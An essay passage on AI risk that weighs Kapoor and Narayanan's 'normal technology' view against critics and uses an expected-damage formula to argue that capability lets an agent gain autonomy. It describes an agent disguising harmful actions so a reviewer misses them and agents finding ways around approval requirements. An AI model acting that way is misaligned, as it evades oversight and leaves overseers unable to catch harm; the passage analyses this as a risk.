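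Slow adoption also offers little protection against an agent that can do harm without being adopted for important work. *Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) reports the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's argument that AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes useful. An accountant who gets half her clients' accounts wrong will soon lose them, but a hacker who succeeds on half of all attempts, and can keep trying, has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change, and propose strengthening the things that attackers target.

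They compare AI accidents to nuclear power plant accidents. They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors because the harm from an unsafe reactor falls mainly on the country that runs it. The comparison fits a hospital's faulty software fairly well but is weaker for agents on the open internet, since OpenAI's careless testing harmed another company, and a wider attack could just as easily have harmed people in another country.

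Some critics dispute the argument from history. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could be a break from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. That seems right. Cane toads took decades to cross Australia, and their slow spread did not make them easier to remove. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan quote, agrees with them about jobs but considers AI abnormal because some of its dangerous abilities surprise even its developers. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* takes the opposite view and lists AI among technologies that have needed regulation, from the printing press to nuclear energy and automated trading. None of the other technologies on the list makes plans. The list is good evidence that regulators can learn to handle very different dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers are alike.

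Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive in arguing that AI isn't so different in kind that ordinary safety methods become useless. By their account, known precautions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Their argument is weaker if "distinctive" refers to a combination of properties, because most of their methods come from fields where the thing being controlled doesn't search for a way out. Computer security is an exception, but the opponent there is a person. Their call for new research on controlling agents also suggests that the old methods need considerable extension.

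### Whether autonomy or capability creates the concern

Autonomy alone is rarely frightening. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone in a home that changes every day and usually does nothing worse than get stuck, while a nuclear weapon is terrifying without any autonomy. One might conclude that capability creates the danger and autonomy only increases it.

A rough formula shows what this would mean. Let n be the number of harmful actions a system attempts in a year, s the share that people stop in time, and d the average damage from each one they miss. The expected damage is then

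n × (1 − s) × d

Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions a year, a reviewer stops 90% of them, and each action that gets through costs $100,000. The expected damage is $100,000 a year. If the owner removes the reviewer, the expected damage rises to $1 million, although the agent is no more capable. If the actions caused no damage, removing the reviewer would make no difference. So far, autonomy only multiplies a danger that comes from elsewhere.

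But capability can also change the other terms. Suppose a better agent does twice as much damage with each harmful action and is also better at making its work look harmless, so that the reviewer stops only half of these actions. The expected damage is now 10 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $1 million. Of this tenfold increase, a factor of two comes from the greater damage per action, and a factor of five comes from the agent escaping supervision, which gives it more autonomy than its owner meant to allow. Planning around obstacles matters so much in the table because it lets an agent use its capability to gain autonomy.

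The toads complicate the idea in the opposite way, because each one can do so little. They cause harm through their numbers, and they could multiply only because they were free to roam. If something can reproduce and nobody can recall it, letting it act on its own can be seriously dangerous even if it has almost no ability.

Autonomy also removes the need for a willing person. If a program only designs dangerous viruses on request, someone has to ask for the design and then make the virus, and most people would refuse. Volkswagen needed engineers who would go along with the deception, and a nuclear strike needs a leader to order it and officers to obey. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face or had the chance to refuse. Laws, professional rules and ordinary decency work by influencing people's decisions, so they have less effect on a harmful action that no person chose.

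Companies can decide how much of this autonomy to build. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI has no inner logic that leads to total automation, and that developers could put more effort into systems that work with people. That would reduce the danger without making AI less capable. Most of the other cases offer no such choice, since nobody can make a pathogen, for example, wait for approval. A company can require its AI agent to wait, but it has to do so before the agent finds a way around the requirement.
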